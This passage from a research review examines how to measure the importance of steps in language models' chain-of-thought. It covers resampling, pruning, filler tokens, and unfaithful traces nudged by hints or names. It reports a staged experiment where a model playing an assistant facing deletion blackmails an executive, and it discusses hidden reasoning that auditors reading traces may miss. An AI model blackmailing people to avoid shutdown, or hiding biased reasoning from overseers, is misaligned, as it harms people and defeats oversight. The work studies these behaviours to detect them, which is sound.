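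The probe works before the model has written the later steps, because a step's activations depend only on the text up to that point. A probe trained on the activations of a different model reading the same trace did about as well as one trained on the activations of the model that wrote it. So different models seem able to work out importance in this sense from the text.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 60% of the time when it was given the full trace and asked whether a marked sentence was removable. The labelled examples show why this is hard. "Let's compute vectors" was an important step in one of gpt-oss-20b's traces, while a sentence summing the numbers from 0 to 26 was removable in another.

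The advantage of activations over text is smaller than the gap between 80% and 60%. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini was given none. Text-only classifiers trained on the same labels did better than Gemini, though still worse than the probes. Gemini's task also differed somewhat from what the labels measure. Its instructions defined a sentence as removable if all later sentences still have logical support without it, while the labels record whether the model still got the right answer. If a step is logically necessary but the model can do without it, Gemini would be right to call it essential but would be marked wrong.

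Anyone who hopes to understand a trace by reading its most important sentences first needs experiments to find them, because a capable reader can't reliably pick them out from the text alone.

### Removing tokens and training a student

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, pruned reasoning token by token. They used ordinary instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models. In each round, they tried deleting every remaining token in turn, and permanently deleted the one whose removal left the rest most probable. Their main objective was

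$$L_{\text{joint}}=\log P(R_K, A\mid Q),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $R_K$ the tokens still kept and $A$ the answer. An alternative objective, $\log P(A\mid Q,R_K)$, considers only the answer.

Under the joint objective, the procedure tends to delete surprising tokens that the later text doesn't depend on, because deleting a token also removes its own log probability from the sum. A token with a probability of 10% contributes −2.3 (in natural logarithms), so deleting it improves the total unless doing so lowers the log probability of the remaining text by more than 2.3. A rarely chosen word such as "wait" would be an early candidate for deletion, even if it had changed the course of the reasoning when the model wrote it.

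On 1,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, numbers and mathematical symbols survived far more often than average, and pronouns disappeared early. Words that announce or organise the next step survived at closer to the average rate. In contrast, resampling in *Thought Anchors* ranks planning sentences above calculations. The steps that are enough to produce an answer can differ from the steps that determine which answer the model reaches. For example, sentence 13 in the hexadecimal trace ranked highest by resampling, although forced accuracy right after it was still zero.

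The deletion experiments show that a small subset of steps is often enough for a model to reach its answer. But none of them started with the pivotal steps and tested whether those steps are enough, so the experiments don't establish the optimistic view.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested whether the pruned text kept what matters by training weaker "student" models to write solutions shortened in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote and pruned the solutions, and the students were Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. Without this training, Llama-2-7B solved 25% of GSM8K problems and under 5% of MATH-500. At every length tested on GSM8K, students did better with greedily pruned solutions than with solutions shortened by four other methods, including random deletion and a classifier trained on GPT-4's judgments of importance. Their accuracy rose smoothly with the share of tokens kept. The ranking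 was the same on MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects.

This experiment has an advantage over forced answering because the student must write the shortened reasoning itself. But training also changes the student. Even training on randomly thinned solutions raised its accuracy above the untrained level, though random deletion doesn't identify the important tokens. The result shows that the pruned text is good teaching material, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on the tokens that were kept. Singh and Hakkani-Tür say that their rankings are not faithful or causal explanations of a model's computation.

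They also found that a token's importance changes as other tokens are deleted. A ranking computed on the full text predicted later deletions much less well than one recomputed as the text shrank. This would happen if tokens can stand in for each other, since a token becomes indispensable once its substitutes are gone.

Repeating the experiment on long traces would take a lot of computation. Halving a text of 300 tokens takes about 34,000 evaluations, and halving one of 4,208 tokens, the average in *Thought Anchors*, would take about 6.6 million. Singh and Hakkani-Tür say they didn't test models like DeepSeek-R1 because of the computation required. They also warn that people may find heavily pruned text hard to interpret even when the model stays accurate.

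### Keeping the tokens that the answer attends to

In *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored each token in long reasoning traces by the total attention it gets from the tokens of the final answer. In one trace of over 12,000 tokens, 21.1% of the tokens scored above the mean. They then had the model answer from the question and only the highest-scoring tokens. With about 30% of the tokens, accuracy was nearly as high as with the whole trace, and much higher than with random or low-scoring tokens.

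In a trace of 12,000 tokens, 30% is still 3,600 tokens. The tokens that the final answer attends to most are also likely to include the places where the trace has already stated that answer. Guo and colleagues don't describe removing these tokens, so in many cases the model may only have had to copy the answer.

They also built DynTS, a method that saves memory while the model is writing. A small added network predicts each token's score. When the memory is full, the system keeps the question, the most recent 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and the 30% or 40% of older tokens with the highest predicted scores. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

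| What the model keeps in memory | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Question, recent text and selected older tokens | 61.9% | 65.3% |
| Question and recent text only | 59.6% | 63.5% |
| Question, recent text and random older tokens | 42.2% | 61.9% |
| Question, recent text and lowest-scoring older tokens | 39.8% | 57.6% |

In the Llama model, keeping the selected tokens scores almost 20 points higher than keeping random ones. But keeping no older tokens at all lowers the score by only about 2 points in either model, so most of the gap for Llama comes from random fragments doing harm rather than from the selected tokens helping. Guo and colleagues conclude that a small set of "decision-critical" tokens steers the model to its answer, but their comparison fits at least as well with the idea that the model can usually continue from the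 question and its last couple of thousand tokens.

Removing a token from memory is also a milder intervention than deleting it from the text. The system removes the stored activations for that token but keeps those for later tokens, which the network computed while it still had access to the removed token. Singh and Hakkani-Tür make the same point about an older method of this kind. The remaining tokens may therefore carry information from the removed ones, so a person who reads only the remaining words may have less information than the model does.

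### Filling in what was cut

A shortened trace is a new input. If the model answers correctly from it, the model may be using the kept steps as it did in the full trace, or it may be recomputing what the experimenter removed.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, show how much a model can fill in. They used forced answering after each segment, a unit of a sentence or more, in correct traces by four reasoning models. The models came to the correct answer so early that, on average, 61% to 93% of the trace after that point was unnecessary. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, at least half of the correct traces needed only their first segment. QwQ-32B's traces on MATH-500 averaged 46 segments, and it is hard to believe that the first of these usually contained the solution. In such cases, the model must have worked out most of the answer without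 the rest of the trace. (The method also counts the earliest prefix that gives a correct answer, so one lucky guess is enough to make the remainder look unnecessary.)

How much of a trace is enough also depends on which model reads it. On MATH-500, Qwen3-30B-Thinking could do without 91% of its own trace, but GPT-4o mini, reading the same traces, could do without only 31%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at extracting an answer from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also be better at solving the problems. Zhai and colleagues claim to measure only whether a model still needs a step, not whether writing the step served no purpose.

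The search for cores excludes problems that the model can usually solve without a trace, but it can't rule out that the model fills in smaller gaps. One HARP problem asks how many weeks a boy must work at $16 a week to earn the $400 he still needs for a bicycle. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote the equation 16w = 400, then worked out the division in several sentences and checked it. Suppose a core keeps the equation and drops the division. The model could still answer 25, because dividing 400 by 16 is easy enough for it to do without writing anything down. The core would then be sufficient but leave out the calculation by which the model reached 25 in the original trace.

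## Is a step's measured influence the same as the work it does?

Once a model has written 16w = 400 in the bicycle problem, it will divide 400 by 16, or write something equivalent, in nearly every rollout. This makes the division a predetermined step. Suppose that 98% of rollouts from just before the division end in 25, and 99% of rollouts from just after it do. The resampling importance of the division is then about 0.006 bits. Counterfactual importance is hard to estimate here because the model rarely writes anything else, and when it does, it usually divides a sentence or two later.

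Low influence doesn't tell us how much work a step does. To find that out, we have to make the step's content wrong or remove it, then see how the rest of the trace changes. The written division may contribute little here, but multiplying two four-digit numbers is much harder without writing anything down.

### Intermediate results as variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. When they trained it to give the product immediately, it began to have trouble multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. It was almost always right when trained to write out every digit-by-digit multiplication first.

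They then stripped the words from the multiplication traces. "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2", and a model trained on these traces did about as well as before, sometimes slightly better. In a more direct test, they altered one number in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the carry is 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result of calculating correctly with the wrong carry. Zhu and colleagues compare the written numbers to variables in a computer program, which later lines use.

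The model followed the altered value less often in multiplication than in the grid problems, and the most common reason was a shortcut. When the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7967 × 1000, the next digit changed as expected but the product didn't. The model apparently copies a number that it has to multiply by 1, without using the full calculation in the trace.

Zhu and colleagues didn't resample, but resampling would predictably have given a flat curve of $p_t$. The model follows a fixed procedure and almost always gets the right answer, so its answer distribution barely changes from one line to the next, even though altering a single carry can change the answer.

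The model can do only so much calculation between one written value and the next. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues had it store each intermediate sum in the grid problem as a single vector instead of as digits, which worked fairly well. When they merged neighbouring sums, so that the model had to do up to three times as much calculation before recording a result, accuracy on the larger numbers fell almost to zero. A routine line can therefore be necessary because the model can't do that step and the next one without recording a result in between.

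These results come from two artificial tasks and one small model trained to follow one procedure. A larger reasoning model might correct a wrong carry, and the test would then understate how much the original carry mattered. The result for number-only traces comes from a retrained model, so it doesn't show that the words had no effect in the original traces. Words play a larger role in ordinary problems, where the model has to choose a method.

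### Filler tokens

The text of a step may show none of the work it does. Filler tokens, for example, are meaningless text, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. The same dots follow every question, so they contain no information about any particular problem.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a network can learn to use filler dots. They trained a very small model (34 million parameters) to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each sum counts. The model solved this perfectly with dots and failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. A network can do this by using each dot to add up one pair of items and then looking for a third item that completes the sum. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included traces with the pair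 sums written out. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, had gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks.

Dots also can't replace every kind of written reasoning. They let a model do many calculations in parallel, but Pfau and colleagues point out that there is no theoretical reason to expect them to help with problems such as deciding whether two points in a large network are connected. A written trace can help with such problems because each step can use the result of the previous one.

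Newer models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Greenblatt with finding this in versions of Gemini and Claude, and confirms it in open-weight models. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The researchers also kept Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, from writing a trace, and filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 46%.

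Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate values of the calculation from the activations at the dots. To test whether the model used these values, they replaced the activations DeepSeek V3 had stored at the dots for one problem with those from another. This changed the answer in 35% of 409 pairs, though the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6%. The dots looked the same in both problems, so any method that compares only the text would have found no difference between the two sets of dots.

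Filler can improve a model's accuracy without doing hidden calculation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 recent models and found that many improved with filler, by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the task and the kind of filler. But in one of their multiplication tests, Qwen3-235B still improved when they blocked the filler from attending to the question. The filler had no access to the problem, so it must have helped in some way other than working on it. The transplanted activations are much better evidence of hidden calculation.

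Unlike the dots, the routine sentences of an ordinary trace can show which calculation the model is doing at that point. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its solution to the same systems of equations, each intermediate value became readable in the activations right before the model wrote it. On this simple task, at least, the model seems to have done each calculation roughly where the text shows it. The predetermined lines are therefore important for an account of the computation, even if their influence as measured by resampling is zero.

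### Do the jumps themselves matter?

If steps with no measured influence can do work, can a step at a large jump do none? Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for sudden changes inside nine open-weight models. They used the logit lens, a technique that applies a network's final output stage to activations from its earlier layers, to see which token those activations already favour. After each step of a trace, they read off the probability of the correct answer. Where it changed sharply although the text gave no sign of reaching the answer, they called the step "hidden reasoning", and they expected the final answer to depend on such steps. (These jumps are in an internal signal, not in the answers of rollouts, so the steps aren't necessarily pivotal ones.)

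Li and colleagues tested this on 410 traces in which hidden reasoning was the only irregularity. They cut each trace just before the jump and made the model answer, then did the same with a cut one or two steps away and with a cut at a random point. Accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher with the cut before the jump than with the nearby cut (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 8.5), and 16.1 points higher than with the random cut. It should have been lower if the step at the jump were necessary. They suggest that the text before the jump was already enough for the model to derive the answer again.

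Li and colleagues arrived at this explanation after their prediction had failed, and the comparison with random cuts adds little support, because a random cut can fall much earlier, when the model has less to work from. In a follow-up on 73 traces that could be cut on either side of the jump, cutting before the jump did 2.7 points worse than cutting nearby, which could easily be chance, while cutting after it did 13.7 points better. They take this as further support, but the advantage appeared only when the model could read the step at the jump, which fits at least as well with that step contributing something. The experiments show that a sudden jump is poor evidence that a step is necessary, but not that such steps are useless.

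The same researchers also tested steps where the signal was nearly flat. They replaced one such step in each trace with text from a different trace, leaving the rest unchanged. Across 1,733 traces, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on average, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a step elsewhere. Most of the flat steps were evidently dispensable, as the optimistic view predicts. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems, where replacing a flat step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. The model's internal estimate of the answer had stopped changing at those steps, but the model still needed their text.

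### Content that comes back

When resampling removes a sentence, the model may write the same thing later. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency and call it resilience. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, they resample again from the new sentence. The original sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives before a continuation appears without it.

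Their stricter measure of importance uses only rollouts in which the content never returns:

$$\text{strict}_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{i-1}(\,\cdot \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,P_i\big),$$

where $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of the new rollout.

This stricter measure can give a very different value from ordinary counterfactual importance. Suppose 85% of rollouts end in a certain action if the model states a plan for it in sentence 20. If the model writes something else there, it usually states the plan later, and 80% still end in the action. If the plan never appears, only 10% do. The ordinary measure compares 80% with 85% and gives 0.01 bits, while the stricter measure compares 10% with 85% and gives 2.02 bits.

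The second number measures the plan's influence rather than sentence 20's. If the plan appears in five sentences of a trace, each may score high even though the model could do without any one of them. The stricter measure is therefore good for finding which ideas an outcome depends on, but not for finding where the model settled on that outcome.

### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a staged scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails. Alex learns from the emails that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

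Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the rollouts end in blackmail, a value of 0.003 corresponds to a change of 3 or 4 percentage points. Planning sentences scored higher. The types of sentence had similar scores on the ordinary measure, so a researcher who used only that measure could not have told which types mattered.

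The higher score for planning is not very surprising, because a rollout that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat against him. The planning sentence is almost the same thing as the outcome. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, and it is consistent with another experiment, in which inserting self-preservation sentences at various points hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

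But removing a sentence about survival from the trace leaves the threat in the prompt. The model can still read the emails about the wipe and the instructions to consider what the situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. If the prompt already supplies the motive, a sentence that repeats it will have little influence even if the motive drives the decision. The experiment shows that these sentences add little to what the model has already read. Testing whether the model would have blackmailed Kyle without the prospect of being wiped would require changing the prompt.

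Values this small are also hard to measure. Two sets of 100 rollouts from the same 50/50 distribution would show a KL divergence of about 0.01 by chance. Average scores well below that suggest either that the estimates combine many sentences or that the outcome was usually close to certain already. In the second case, a self-preservation sentence could do little to change the outcome. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs in these models.

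### When either of two steps is enough

The content that replaces a missing step need not resemble it. Suppose that a solution requires a certain number, and that the model works it out once with a formula and again, several sentences later, by counting cases. Removing the steps from the trace in every combination might give these results:

| Steps left in the trace | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
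| Formula only | 90% |
| Counting only | 90% |
| Neither | 10% |

As with the repeated sum in the hexadecimal trace, removing one step at a time hides what the two do together, and here it gives both an influence of zero. Someone who then discarded every step with no influence would throw away both, and accuracy would fall by 80 points. Removing the pair together reveals the loss. One can express how far the steps stand in for each other as

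$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{formula}) - v(\text{counting}) + v(\text{neither}),$$

where $v$ is the accuracy with the named steps in place. Here $I$ is 90 − 90 − 90 + 10 = −80 points, and the negative sign indicates that the steps are substitutes.

If the model needed both steps and its accuracy was 10% whenever either was missing, $I$ would be +80 points. Removing each step on its own would then lower accuracy by 80 points, so the two influences would add up to 160 points, although removing both steps would lower accuracy by only 80. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a common way to divide the credit. It averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added, which gives each step 40 points in both cases. This adds up to the right total, but it doesn't show whether the model needed both steps or either one would have been enough, so it's worth reporting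 $I$ as well.

The stricter measure from *Thought Branches* might not detect this pair, because it is based on similarity of meaning, and a formula and a count of cases may have little in common except their result. Testing every pair would detect it, but a trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, which would take over a million rollouts at 100 per pair. Even that would miss groups of three substitutes. In practice, researchers would have to choose likely pairs first, such as steps that arrive at the same number.

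Ordinary resampling has an advantage over deletion here because the model generates the rest of the trace again and may not write the second step. If it always counts the cases whenever it hasn't used the formula, replacing the formula doesn't change accuracy. If it does so only half the time, accuracy without the formula is 50%, halfway between 90% and 10%, and the formula's measured influence is 40 points. Zero influence under resampling suggests that the model has a reliable alternative, whereas zero influence under deletion may just mean that this trace happened to contain one. The counting step has zero measured influence either way, because the formula is already in every prefix used to resample it.

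### What a contrastive explanation can leave out

A defender of the optimistic view can accept all of this and still leave predetermined steps out of the explanation. To explain why a model answered 19 rather than 20, we need to know how the rollouts that end in 19 differ from those that end in 20. A calculation that appears in both groups doesn't distinguish them. A calculation that always follows from a certain choice of method does, but it is already implied once we name that choice. Similarly, an accident report might include that a driver ran a red light, but not that both cars' engines were running.

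This is a good reply, and it also covers substitute steps as long as the model reliably writes one when the other is missing. It doesn't cover pairs of steps that only look unimportant because someone deleted them one at a time. It may have been uncertain whether the model would write either step in such a pair, and the answer may have depended on whether it did.

Whether a step is predetermined also depends on the model and the prefix. In the problem about the dimensions of a box, Qwen2.5-7B often got a simple piece of arithmetic wrong, so the line with that arithmetic produced one of the largest rises in its trace. In a trace from a model that never makes that mistake, the same line could have no measurable influence. An explanation without that line would be adequate for such a model but would miss a turning point in Qwen2.5-7B's trace.

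What an explanation can leave out also depends on the comparison. Suppose a model notices Kyle's affair in every rollout. The sentence where it notices the affair then doesn't help explain why one rollout ends in blackmail and another in a polite appeal. But if we want to know why the model considered blackmail at all, we should compare with a prompt that doesn't mention the affair, and that sentence becomes one of the first things to include.

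## What if the influence is spread over the whole trace?

A contrastive explanation depends on finding the place where rollouts with different outcomes diverge, and some traces may have no such place. The best evidence comes from experiments in which something in the prompt influences a model's answer but the trace never mentions it. Researchers call such a trace unfaithful.

### Transplanting a hinted trace

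Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer in the prompt, for instance that a professor thinks the answer is B. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer and did not mention the hint.

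They then cut this trace after sentence $i$, placed the first $i$ sentences after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. Repeating this procedure, called transplanting, for every sentence gives a curve:

$$h_i = P(\text{hinted answer}\mid \text{question without hint},\, S_1,\dots,S_i).$$

At $h_0$ the model starts from the bare question, and at $h_N$ it has the whole trace of $N$ sentences in front of it.

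If the hint stayed in the prompt, it could influence every new sentence, and nobody could separate its influence from that of the sentences already written. Without the hint, any preference for the hinted answer beyond $h_0$ must come from the transplanted text. An earlier account of this work, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives the example of a 30-sentence trace. The model might give the hinted answer 10% of the time from the question alone and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences, so those sentences would have added 20 percentage points.

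The hinted answer became more likely over the whole length of the trace, and Macar and colleagues write that it usually did so gradually, without a spike at any one sentence. Their abstract is more categorical, describing "smooth and cumulative influences rather than single-step pivots". A hint that worked by framing the question would have produced a rise near the start, and a hint that tipped the final weighing of the evidence would have produced one near the end. If the hint had made the model write plainly illogical sentences, the unhinted model might have retracted them, and the curve would have stayed low. "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to go back over its reasoning.

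They call this nudged reasoning, because the hint only makes some sentences a little more likely. A sentence that favours the hinted answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. (These are illustrative figures from the earlier account.) If a trace has 30 places where such a sentence could appear, it will contain an average of 1.5 without the hint and 3 with it. The probability of exactly three is 13% without the hint and 24% with it, so finding three in a single trace is very weak evidence of a hint.

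### Do single traces rise gradually?

The paper plots ten of the 40 curves individually and summarises all 40 by their median and quartiles. The median can be smooth even if the individual curves are not. Suppose every trace makes exactly two jumps, at random places, the first from 30% to an intermediate level and the second to 100%. If the intermediate levels are spread evenly between 30% and 100%, the median over many traces stays at 30% for the first 29% of the trace, then rises continuously until it reaches 100% at 71% of the way through. Anyone who looked only at the median would see influence building up gradually, although all the influence in each trace comes from two steps.

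The ten individual curves are therefore better evidence, and the claim that the rise is "usually" gradual has to rest mainly on them. "Usually" allows for exceptions, but Macar and colleagues don't count the traces that contain a jump or report how much of each rise comes from its largest step.

Noise also limits what a single curve can show. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, one person's undated re-run of the experiment, reports that the rate of the hinted answer in the original data rises from 30% to 99% on average over 28 of the questions. Spread evenly over 30 sentences, that is 2.3 points per sentence, well below the standard error of up to 7 points. An even rise would therefore look much the same as one made up of a few real steps of 10 points each, though large jumps would still stand out. So the curves can show that a trace has no dominant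 step, but not that all its sentences matter equally.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports, in a footnote, a comparison of token probabilities with and without the hint. The sentences with the largest rises in the likelihood of the hinted answer also tended to be those the hint affected most. This is good evidence that the hint caused at least part of the rise. It also means that some sentences stand out, so someone who studies only influential steps would have something to find.

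### How much of the rise comes from the hint?

The size of the rise, from 30% to 99%, is not evidence about the hint. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, so $h_N$ had to be close to 100%. The percentage tends to rise in any traces selected by their outcome, including correct ones. It would also have to rise in a trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

Such traces would make the right control. They should be easy to find, because the model gives the hinted answer about 30% of the time on average without the hint, and the researchers had already collected 100 unhinted answers per question. Researchers could cut and resample these traces in the same way and compare the curves. If the curves had the same shape, the gradual climb would be typical of how this model reasons toward that answer, and the hint would only make it do so more often. If the hinted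 curves were smoother, the hint's influence would be spread over the trace. Macar and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The re-run contains something close to it. Its author transplanted hinted traces from the 14-billion-parameter model into two much smaller models, then did the same with unhinted traces that had reached the correct answer. The table shows how often the small models gave the answer the transplanted trace was leading to.

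| Model that continues the trace | Transplanted trace | From the bare question | After the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | hinted, wrong answer | 30% | 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | unhinted, correct answer | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | hinted, wrong answer | 30% | 77% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | unhinted, correct answer | 36% | 84% |

The unhinted traces influenced the small models about as strongly as the hinted ones did, which confirms that we can learn little about the hint from the total rise. The comparison doesn't settle whether the hint's influence is spread over the whole trace, because the unhinted traces ended in a different answer and the original model wasn't included. The re-run also showed that some questions are repeated in the original data, so the 47 problems contain only 38 distinct questions.

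The count of "Wait" does not have the same weakness, since it covers all the traces and not just those that followed the hint. It may still partly reflect shorter traces. The researchers also tested whether a hint works mainly by suppressing self-correction. They found that it affects self-correction but found no evidence that this explains the whole effect.

The optimistic view depends more on the shape of the curve than on its cause. If the curve climbs evenly to a wrong answer, the trace has no pivotal step, whether a hint or chance led the model there. However, the transplanted curve shows how much of the preference is in the text. Resampling with the hint left in place would usually give a curve that starts higher, because the hint raises the chance of the hinted answer before the model has written a word. If the hint alone raised that chance from 30% to 80%, the prompt would account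 for most of the change, leaving little for any sentence to contribute.

### Counting sentences in job applications

If a nudge mainly changes how often certain sentences appear, the natural way to find it is to count sentences across many traces. Macar and colleagues did this by asking Qwen3-8B to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They kept each resume the same but changed the name, using stereotypically Black and White names for both women and men. They chose eight resumes that received mixed decisions, averaging 46% yes, and collected 500 traces for each resume and name, for a total of 16,000. For each resume, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and sorted the sentences into 32 clusters of similar meaning.

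They drew only one rollout from each point in a trace. A single yes or no is useless for judging one sentence, but the errors shrink when one averages over a whole cluster $C$:

$$\text{effect}(C)=\operatorname*{mean}_{s_i\in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)-p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\big].$$

A reminder that the decision was only about an interview raised the chance of a yes on all eight resumes, by up to 7.5 percentage points. On one resume, noting that the candidate speaks English and Spanish lowered the chance of a yes by 5.9 points.

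Many of the smaller effects are probably noise. A cluster of 2,000 sentences has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and many of the published effects are smaller than that. On one resume, two clusters contain almost the same sentence about the candidate's skills but have effects of −1.9 and +3.7 points. Macar and colleagues write that describing a candidate as overqualified encourages a no, yet "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences that most favour a yes on four of the eight resumes.

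To look for bias, they compared the traces for Black female and White male names. Clusters that favoured an interview tended to be somewhat more common for the Black female names; the correlation between a cluster's difference in frequency and its effect was 0.25. On one resume, the sentence "But his skills are relevant" was about 1.7 times as common for the Black female names (if the published logarithm is natural) and raised the chance of a yes by 0.9 percentage points. A reader who saw that sentence in a single trace would not take it for a sign of bias.

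They also used a regression to estimate how much of the gap in decisions disappears after controlling for which clusters occur in a trace. On average, 77.5% of it did, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight resumes. This figure may be too high, because the regression used which sentences appeared, not their effects under resampling. "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a no in 99% of cases, but it has almost no effect because the earlier text already determines the answer. Any cluster of such sentences would account for part of the gap without explaining what caused it.

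The small average effects don't rule out pivotal steps in individual traces. A remark about seniority could raise the chance of a yes by 40 points in one trace and lower it by 40 in another, and the average would be zero. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a possible example. The candidate's name affected how often the model called the candidate too senior, and how often it then pointed out the value of seniority. Resampling could find the pivotal step in any one of these traces, but the bias is in how often the model makes each remark.

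### Patterns across all the traces for one prompt

Counting also works for a single prompt. Some researchers look for patterns that recur across the traces a model writes for one prompt, which they collectively call its global chain of thought. One method samples about 1,000 traces, splits them into short statements and merges those with the same meaning, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3". Each trace then becomes a path through a graph of shared steps. A coarser method has a language model list the main strategies, with keywords for each, and records the order in which each trace uses them.

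On the hexadecimal problem, the coarser method found two strategies, converting to decimal and counting bits per digit, and many traces switched between them several times. If R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also tends to switch, sentence 13 still explains why the trace discussed earlier reached 19, but the model might well have made the same switch to decimal a few sentences later. Its general tendency to check one method against the other would then explain why it has a fair chance of finding the right answer.

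The finer graph also helps to predict outcomes. One can find paths in the graph that resemble the beginning of a trace and see how often they ended in a correct answer. On six short puzzles, this gave a smaller average error than matching the text without merging similar statements, and about the same error as Gemini 3 Pro given 20 sample traces. Prediction would be most useful when the outcome is still nearly even, but in those cases the method had larger errors than simpler methods that almost always predicted between 30% and 50%. The approach is at an early stage, since the graphs are dense and have no obvious structure, and these tests did not involve bias or misconduct.

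### Searching the pivotal steps for bias and misconduct

An auditor might rank the 30 sentences of a hinted trace by measured influence and read the top three. If the probability of the hinted answer rises evenly over the trace, these three sentences account for only a tenth of the rise, and sampling noise may have put them at the top. If none of them mentions the hint and each is a reasonable remark about the question, the auditor would probably conclude that nothing is wrong.

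Reading the whole trace might not help much either. In informal tests for *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, weaker models found no fault with the hinted traces. Frontier models often agreed with the flawed reasoning, even though they could easily answer the same questions on their own. A classifier that used only word counts could tell hinted from unhinted traces 65% to 75% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to establish that a particular trace was hinted.

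In the re-run, Qwen3-1.7B resisted the hinted trace but followed the correct one on 7 of 35 questions, and did the reverse on 6 others. In both groups, before it saw any transplanted text, the model was already leaning towards the answer it stuck with, so its resistance on the 7 questions doesn't show that it can detect bias.

Comparing the model's answers with and without the hint reliably exposed the hint's influence. This doesn't require reading traces, but someone has to suspect the right part of the prompt to vary it. For biases that nobody has thought of, counting sentences across many traces may suggest what to test.

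The optimistic view is more plausible for misconduct that takes planning. A hidden goal can nudge a model towards a sentence only if the network can detect, within the computation for the next token, that the sentence serves the goal. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that this prevents complicated schemes, because the model would have to work them out in writing. The blackmail experiment fits this argument, since the sentences that stated the plan scored high on the stricter measure of importance. But the argument assumes that the model plans in language a reader can follow. It also does not rule out harm from many small decisions, such as those of a government adviser whose every recommendation slightly favours conflict.

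None of these experiments shows how common diffuse influence is. Macar and colleagues selected questions where the hint worked and resumes where the model wavered, and they cite earlier work in which more than 80% of hints failed to change the answer. Their results also don't count against the optimistic view for traces with one or two dominant jumps, as many mathematical solutions seem to have. Even in those traces, a hint could make the model somewhat more likely to take the step that leads to the jump. Studying that step would explain how the trace reached its answer, but only a comparison with other traces would show that the hint had made the step more common.

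## Does the text of a pivotal step explain why the model wrote it?

Sentence 13 of the hexadecimal trace shows that the model was about to calculate the value in decimal, but it doesn't explain why the model turned to decimal at that point when, in another rollout, it converted the first digit to 0110 instead.

A model writes a pivotal step partly by chance. In the anatomy question, the network assigned the token "anterior" a probability of 14%, and a random draw then determined whether the model wrote it. An explanation can only cover why the probability was 14% rather than, say, 1% or 60%. Any earlier sentence may have contributed to that probability, and so may something in the prompt that the trace never mentions, such as the hints in the transplanting experiment. The trace also doesn't record how the network's layers processed all this text.

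### Tokens as state

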